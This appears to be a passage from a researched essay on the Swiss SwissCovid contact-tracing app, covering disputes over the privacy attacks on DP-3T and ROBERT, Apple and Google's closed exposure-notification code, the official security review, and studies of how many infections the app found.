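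Trusted hardware would instead make recorded identifiers useless. The server would encrypt the list of patients' keys so that only a protected area of the phone's processor could read it. That area would do the matching and give the app only the exposure measurements for each day. An attacker who recorded identifiers with a homemade receiver would have nothing to compare them with. Vaudenay had proposed something similar in April, with genuine apps encrypting their broadcasts under a shared, changing key, and had said trusted hardware seemed unavoidable. The two sides were therefore closer on this remedy than their exchanges suggest. However, the remedy required the cooperation of Apple, Google and the makers of Android phones, and it would not stop the attack with many accounts.

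GAEN keeps received identifiers in a privileged part of the operating system, where users and other apps cannot reach them, but leaves the list of patients' keys readable. On Android, even this isolation was incomplete for a time. AppCensus' *Why Google Should Stop Logging Contact-Tracing Data* reported that Google's software wrote crucial information to a system log that hundreds of other apps could read. It described this as an implementation error, not a flaw in decentralized tracing.

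### Whom to trust with the data

In May Vaudenay answered the inherent-risk argument by pointing out that a central server can limit and audit accounts. To register with ROBERT, an attacker has to solve a CAPTCHA, and an account stops working once the server has told it of an exposure. A hundred dummy accounts can therefore reveal at most a hundred diagnoses. He admitted that a CAPTCHA was probably not enough and suggested allowing one account per person, although enforcing that might require the server to know more about its users. He argued that attacks on decentralized systems were undetectable and could operate on a wide scale. Troncoso and colleagues conceded part of this in the white paper, writing that centralized designs hide when and how often a user met a patient.

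Vaudenay was just as critical of the central server. A corrupt authority could record the real name behind each pseudonym at registration, and an insider could leak the server's secret to discredit the system. Changing the secret regularly would limit the damage to one period, but the protections against a malicious authority were mostly legal. Both kinds of system therefore rely on the law to prevent the abuse they are most vulnerable to, which is abuse by the state in ROBERT and by anyone else in DP-3T. Vaudenay concluded that none of the proposals preserved privacy "to any acceptable sense".

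The state could also identify DP-3T users who report an infection. Avitabile and colleagues noted that the health authority gives an upload code to a patient whose name it knows, and the server receives that code with the patient's keys. If the authority and the server's operator share their records, they can link the name to the keys without an antenna to pick up Bluetooth signals, even in the unlinkable design.

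The joint statement of 19 April emphasized a different concern, that some tracing systems would turn into surveillance by governments or companies. Its signatories wanted to reject "without further discussion" any solution that allowed someone to reconstruct invasive information about the population, such as a graph of who had met whom. The text in HGI's *Researchers publish joint statement on privacy friendly corona tracing app* also applauds Google and Apple's plans and cautions against collecting private information on users.

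Vaudenay replied that none of the statement's four closing principles mentioned decentralization, and that its test for rejecting systems could exclude decentralized ones too. He also noted that the French privacy regulator, CNIL, had approved ROBERT. He was right that "privacy-preserving" described the low-cost design too generously, since the DP-3T team wrote that people with receivers could track patients locally. But the signatories were worried about the whole population, and a corrupt central server could expose every user, whereas a published key exposes one patient for a few days, to people who recorded that patient's phone.

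### Following phones without a published key

The white paper promised that nobody could track users who had not reported a diagnosis. This depends on how two parts of each Bluetooth message change. The identifier and the device address both change regularly, but if they change at different moments, an observer can use the one that stayed the same to link the old and new values of the other. Vaudenay had warned of this in April, and Avitabile and colleagues thought GAEN had solved it by changing both together.

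Vaudenay and Vuagnoux showed that some phones running SwissCovid did not change their identifier and address at the same time. They called their demonstration "Little Thumb", after the fairy-tale boy who leaves a trail of pebbles. For example, a phone might send identifier 1 from address A, then briefly identifier 2 from address A, and then identifier 2 from address B. Anyone who receives all three messages can tell that they came from the same phone, because the second shares an address with the first and an identifier with the third.

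The attacker must have a receiver in range at each change, and cannot learn a name or a diagnosis from the trail alone. But the attack works on healthy users and requires no published key. None of DP-3T's more resource-intensive designs would have prevented it, because the fault was in how the phone timed its Bluetooth messages, which the app could not control.

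## The SwissCovid dispute: closed code, official replies and the app's results

GAEN performed most of SwissCovid's functions. The app itself mainly passed keys between GAEN and the servers and decided whether to warn its user. Apple and Google therefore controlled the essential part of an official Swiss health app, and the Swiss could not read GAEN's code. Vaudenay and Vuagnoux put this ahead of the attacks in their June report.

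### A report under embargo

Two federal computer security teams, CSIRT FOITT and GovCERT.ch, had examined the system before the public could. Their *Risk Estimation and Recommendations for Swiss Proximity Tracing App* (2020), dated 25 May, rated the remaining risk as low for the protocol, servers and apps, and as medium for supporting systems such as the login services for medical staff. The developers were then moving the app from its own Bluetooth code to GAEN. The teams tried both versions but tested the older one more thoroughly than the GAEN version that the public received.

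The public security test opened on 28 May. A disclosure clause kept Vaudenay and Vuagnoux's report of 5 June confidential until 16 June. In *The Dark Side of SwissCovid*, they complain that parliament discussed and approved the SwissCovid law in the meantime, while others criticized a report the two were not free to publish. According to the page's chronology, parliament adopted the law on 19 June, so members had only three days with the public report before the final vote.

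They had told the agency that the source code was hard to obtain, had almost no comments and kept changing, so nobody had time to audit the final version. The NCSC accepted that the documentation could improve. It rejected the complaint about time, saying that the test was producing useful results and that all of them were on its website. The two wrote in the margin that their own report wasn't there, and asked how the agency chose what to publish.

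The NCSC's final report, *Abschlussbericht Public Security Test des SwissCovid Proximity Tracing Systems* (24 June 2020), counted 81 submissions. Most were technical questions or suggestions for improvement, and 11 concerned security. The agency judged none of the 11 critical and favoured launching the app, which went live the next day.

Two fixes in July gave the critics some support. According to *Current reports* (2026), a page by BACS, the NCSC's successor, technicians removed the future-dated dummy keys on 17 July, after Paul-Olivier Dehaye had reported them, and fixed the faulty authorization check by 27 July. Both problems were in the Swiss part of the system, whose code was public. Nobody outside the two companies could inspect GAEN's code in the same way, and Dehaye and Reardon wrote in *SwissCovid* that this had hindered a complete audit.

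### What "open source" covered

The NCSC mainly argued that "open source" describes an application, not the operating system beneath it, since people write open-source programs for Windows. Vaudenay and Vuagnoux replied that GAEN on Android was part of Google Play Services, not the operating system. Owners can remove Google Play Services, and Bluetooth still works on phones without it. The earlier version of SwissCovid had run on such phones.

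The agency also called GAEN "only the interface, not the communication protocol", which is hard to reconcile with what GAEN did. But Vaudenay and Vuagnoux also overstated their case when they said that DP-3T had become a "non-transparent centralized" system. Ben's record of his contacts was still on his phone. Google or Apple could in principle have changed the software to collect it, but that is a different risk from a server that routinely receives such records.

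The NCSC had a better argument. It admitted that GAEN was not open source and that it had not tested GAEN thoroughly, but pointed out that companies that wanted to spy could do so deeper in the operating system, which already has access to far more information about the user than a tracing app does. GAEN also kept the contact data away from other apps and limited what health authorities could see. Vaudenay and Vuagnoux had conceded that a closed interface brought some security if the companies deserved trust. So the closed code probably added little to the danger from Apple and Google, but it meant that the Swiss authorities were vouching for software they had not been able to inspect.

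Recent phones came with GAEN or received it whether or not their owners wanted SwissCovid. Vaudenay and Vuagnoux also objected that this put EPFL's work on the phones of people who had never consented to it. In August they added that the software stayed inactive until the owner installed an authorized app, which considerably weakens the objection. They also feared that GAEN might keep recording encounters after a user had switched tracing off, but offered no evidence that it did.

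On several smaller points the agency gave ground or referred to someone else:

- **Amazon's servers.** Amazon distributed the public list of keys, while patients' uploads went directly to federal servers. Vaudenay and Vuagnoux thought this might be harmless but wanted specifications to check it against.
- **Proof of a warning.** The NCSC agreed that a decentralized app cannot prove to an employer that its user received an alert. A hotline or another third party would have to confirm it.
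- **Tracking.** The agency called the risk known and documented, and said users could turn tracing off in places they considered sensitive. The two wrote "Where?" beside the first claim and asked for the advice to be made very visible. In what looks like a later version, the NCSC supplied a reference, to its paper on replay attacks.
- **Personal data.** The agency relied on the federal data protection commissioner, who had found the system compliant.

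The last point mattered more than the reply suggests. If the published keys and the identifiers were not personal data, anyone could lawfully collect the identifiers that phones broadcast, but if they were, patients might claim a right to erase keys that every phone had already downloaded. Vaudenay and Vuagnoux held that they were pseudonyms and therefore personal data. Troncoso, Bogdanov and colleagues reported in *Deploying Decentralized, Privacy-Preserving Proximity Tracing* (2022) that legal experts had also classed the keys as pseudonymous personal data under European law, and that this had slowed the exchange of keys between countries.

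The law required public source code and specifications for all components of the system. On 24 June the government issued an ordinance that omitted GAEN from its list of components. It described generating keys, exchanging identifiers and finding matches as tasks the app performed "with the help of an interface of the operating system", and exempted that interface from the source-code rule. Vaudenay and Vuagnoux accepted in 2022 that this seemed to follow the letter of the law, but thought it distorted its spirit, and concluded that parliament "has been deceived".

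The two critics' evidence did not establish deception. Apple and Google had published GAEN's specifications in April, and the critics' warning about the conflict became public before the final vote. Their argument from the joint statement of 19 April, which DP-3T members had written, was stronger. The statement required implementations to be open to public analysis, "including any sub-components provided by companies". SwissCovid did not meet that standard when it launched. On 21 July Apple released sample code and Google released part of its code, but outsiders could run neither.

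Other reviewers were less critical. SocietyByte's *The SwissCovid app* (2020) assessed the app against ten criteria from the Chaos Computer Club, a German hackers' association. The app met six and partly met the other four, and the researchers could not recommend it "without reservation" on security and privacy grounds.

### Dependence on Apple and Google

The DP-3T team welcomed the companies' adoption of a decentralized approach but also called for an external audit of the code. Vaudenay and Vuagnoux wrote in August 2020 that they had seen no evidence of one.

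By 2022 Troncoso and colleagues were openly critical of what the companies had built. They accepted that a tracing protocol depends on the operating system, but wrote that GAEN "went beyond the necessary integration" and left app makers few choices. GAEN's first version could not add up a user's exposure over a day, which was how the Swiss epidemiologists wanted to measure it. SwissCovid had to make several queries to GAEN instead, which delayed warnings by up to eight hours.

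Another problem arose because GAEN at first withheld each daily key until the day was over, to make replay harder. A patient who reported on Friday afternoon might still be infectious that evening, so most apps sent Friday's key on Saturday without asking again. The authorization for that second upload had to stay valid overnight, and someone might misuse it to upload false keys. Older iPhones such as the iPhone 6 got GAEN support only after six months, by which time some of their owners had lost interest.

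Troncoso and colleagues credited the companies with creating an international standard quickly, but objected that two firms had decided which tracing apps could exist and how they worked. They wanted governments to build more software capacity of their own. Vaudenay and Vuagnoux had complained of much the same loss of sovereignty. Troncoso's team described it as a constraint imposed by the smartphone market, whereas the two critics wrote that DP-3T had opened the way for the companies to secure their monopolies. They argued that Switzerland could have built an app without GAEN, as other countries had, but admitted that those apps had battery problems.

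### How many infections the app found

DP-3T's privacy design made its benefits hard to measure. No server recorded how many warnings the phones had shown. Even the number of active users was an estimate, which the health office eventually based on the dummy uploads each app sent every five days on average.

Vaudenay and Vuagnoux made a rough calculation in July 2020. SwissCovid can catch an infectious encounter only if the infected person uses it and reports, and the other person uses it too. If those two things are independent, the chance is

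$$\frac{r}{c} \times \frac{u}{p}$$

Here *r* is the number of patients who reported through the app, *c* the number of diagnosed cases, *u* the number of active users and *p* the population. In the week of 6 July, 72 of 599 patients reported, and about one million of eight million residents used the app. The result is 12% × 12.5%, or 1.5%, assuming that both phones are switched on and always detect the encounter.

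The first substantial data came from Salathé, Althaus and colleagues (2020), in *Early evidence of effectiveness of digital contact tracing for SARS-CoV-2 in Switzerland*, with Troncoso among the authors. Between 23 July and 10 September, Switzerland confirmed 12,456 infections. Doctors had stated the reason for the test on 7,842 of the forms, and 41 of those named SwissCovid. After allowing for the missing answers, Salathé and colleagues estimated 65 such cases. They then asked how many infected contacts the app would find per reporting patient if all the contacts used it:

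$$\varepsilon = \frac{n}{c\mu} = \frac{65}{1645 \times 0.167} \approx 0.24$$

In this formula, *n* is the number of cases, 65, *c* is the number of patients who reported through the app, and μ is the share of the population using it. The result is close to the 0.23 and 0.38 that large studies of manual tracing in Taiwan and South Korea had found. But dividing by μ removes the effect of low uptake. The 65 cases were about 0.5% of the infections confirmed in those weeks.

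App users also tend to know other app users. In a Zurich cohort, 71% of patients' contacts had SwissCovid, and Salathé and colleagues acknowledged that using this figure lowers the estimate of 0.24 to 0.06. The same correction would raise the critics' 1.5% to about 8.5%, although people who volunteer for a COVID-19 study are probably keener on the app than most.

For Vaudenay and Vuagnoux, a warning was useful only if the recipient isolated because of it, had not already heard from a contact tracer or the patient, and later tested positive, which a tick on a form doesn't establish. They took up Dehaye's point from September 2020 that people in quarantine without symptoms had to pay for a test, but a SwissCovid warning entitled them to a free one. Some of the 41 may therefore have named the app when tracers had already found them. Vaudenay and Vuagnoux called it "very likely" that all 41 were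 in that position, but they had no data to show it. Salathé and colleagues pointed to reasons the count could be too low, such as people who received a warning and isolated without taking a test.

The critics then compared the results of a simulation study of the canton of Zurich with national figures. The table shows their calculation of the infections attributed to the app as a share of all confirmed cases.

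| Period in 2020 | Canton of Zurich | Switzerland |
|---|---|---|
| 1–30 September | 1.56% | 0.58% |
| 1–15 October | 1.79% | 0.54% |
| 16–31 October | 0.59% | 0.18% |

Their figure of about 1% therefore overstates the share for the country as a whole. The share also fell in late October, when cases surged and human tracers most needed help. Both sides expected the number of infections found to grow with the square of uptake, because both people in a contact need the app. Doubling the number of users would have raised the share from 1% to 4%, which Vaudenay and Vuagnoux still considered negligible.

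The British app, which also ran on GAEN, did better. According to Vaudenay and Vuagnoux's summary of a study by Wymant and colleagues, 28% of the population of England and Wales used it, against a Swiss peak of 22%. About 6% of the people it warned tested positive, compared with about 1% in Switzerland, and 72% of infected users reported their infection, against 43%. The study's best-known result was that the app prevented between 300,000 and 600,000 infections in the last quarter of 2020. The critics called this highly speculative, because it assumed that people infected nobody else after a warning and then projected the avoided infections forward. They considered the underlying counts more reliable, and calculated from them that the app might have found 5.5% of all cases. They also suspected that cautious people had chosen to install it. Even so, the difference in results between two apps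 on the same software suggests that some of SwissCovid's weakness lay in how Switzerland ran it. Swiss patients had to wait for a code before they could report, sometimes for days, while British users could report with a click.

Bluetooth measured distance poorly in both countries. In the Swiss laboratory tests, 89.6% of signals from a phone 1.5 metres away passed the looser attenuation limit, as did 84.2% of signals from 3 metres away. Vaudenay and Vuagnoux also calculated that if people keep moving, GAEN registers a 15-minute contact only about 52% of the time because of the gaps between its scans. Troncoso and colleagues replied that the purpose was to estimate exposure over time, and that patients in a tracing interview also judge distances badly. That is a reasonable defence of using an imprecise tool, but it gives no estimate of how many warnings were wrong.

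### Quarantine a day earlier

The app's main advantage was supposed to be speed. Ballouz, Menges and colleagues (2021), in *Adherence and Association of Digital Proximity Tracing App Notifications With Earlier Time*, studied 261 close contacts in Zurich, mostly from August and September 2020. Among contacts who did not live with the infected person, the 43 who received an app warning entered quarantine a median of two days after exposure, compared with three days for the 138 who received none.

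Vaudenay and Vuagnoux objected that people who install a tracing app may be more careful anyway. NCRC's *Digital proximity tracing app notifications lead to faster quarantine in non-household contacts*, a review from Johns Hopkins University, raised the same concern. Ballouz and colleagues had addressed it by comparing only app users with one another, and the difference remained. Vaudenay and Vuagnoux did not mention this comparison.

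The timing of the warnings is harder to explain away, because only 9 of the 73 contacts who received one got it before a tracer called. Excluding household members, it was 8 of 43. It is difficult to see how the app could have brought quarantine forward for the other 35, unless its warning made them take the tracer's call more seriously. Vaudenay and Vuagnoux concluded that this "definitely proves" the app had nothing to do with the speed of quarantine. It can't prove that, because eight people did hear from the app first, and six of them said they had begun quarantine on their own initiative. The study also recruited its contacts from the tracers' lists, so it could not include people whom only the app could have warned, such as the stranger on Anna's train.

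Troncoso and colleagues wrote in 2022 that studies had shown that apps notified contacts outside the household faster than manual tracing did. The Zurich data do not support this for most of the people studied. In *Individual-Level Evaluation of the Exposure Notification Cascade in the SwissCovid Digital Proximity*, Ballouz, Menges and colleagues (2022) more cautiously called the effects of such apps promising but wrote that several challenges had kept the apps from fully achieving the desired results.

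### The charge of lobbying

The critics also objected to how DP-3T's members had behaved. In August 2020 Vaudenay and Vuagnoux complained that the same researchers had designed the system, analysed its security, written the software and tested it, and that some also sat on the national science task force that advised the government. "In normal circumstances, this would be called a conflict of interest," they wrote. In 2022 they accused the developers of "scientific lobbying" and said that EPFL's media service had slanted what the press heard. They also said that public statements had omitted or played down known flaws.

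*Early evidence* had 20 authors, ten of whom had also signed the DP-3T white paper. Others worked for the federal offices that ran the app. The paper disclosed that EPFL received funding for the research and development of SwissCovid from the Basel-based Fondation Botnar, and that the Zurich researchers had money from the canton and the Federal Office of Public Health. Readers could therefore see who was assessing whose work, but the evaluation was still not independent. In their 2022 retrospective, Troncoso and colleagues named the same foundation and said they had helped deploy five apps, but did not address the accusation of lobbying.

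The evidence that flaws were played down is mixed. The DP-3T white paper described many of the attacks, including the tracking of patients, but the public health office told users that the published keys were anonymous and that nobody could use them to obtain personal information. This was untrue, because anyone who had recorded the Bluetooth signals from a patient's phone could do so.

Vaudenay and Vuagnoux went further in the conclusion of their 2022 paper and wrote of "forging proofs". Their evidence concerns optimistic readings of weak studies, and nothing in the paper shows that anyone invented data. In July 2020 they had written that they had no doubt about the good will of everyone involved.

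The law obliged the government to shut SwissCovid down if it proved too ineffective, but the two pointed out that the law set no measure of success and no date for a review. Ubique, the app's developer, says the app was deactivated in April 2022. Most European countries suspended their apps in the first half of that year, along with the testing and tracing programmes they were part of.
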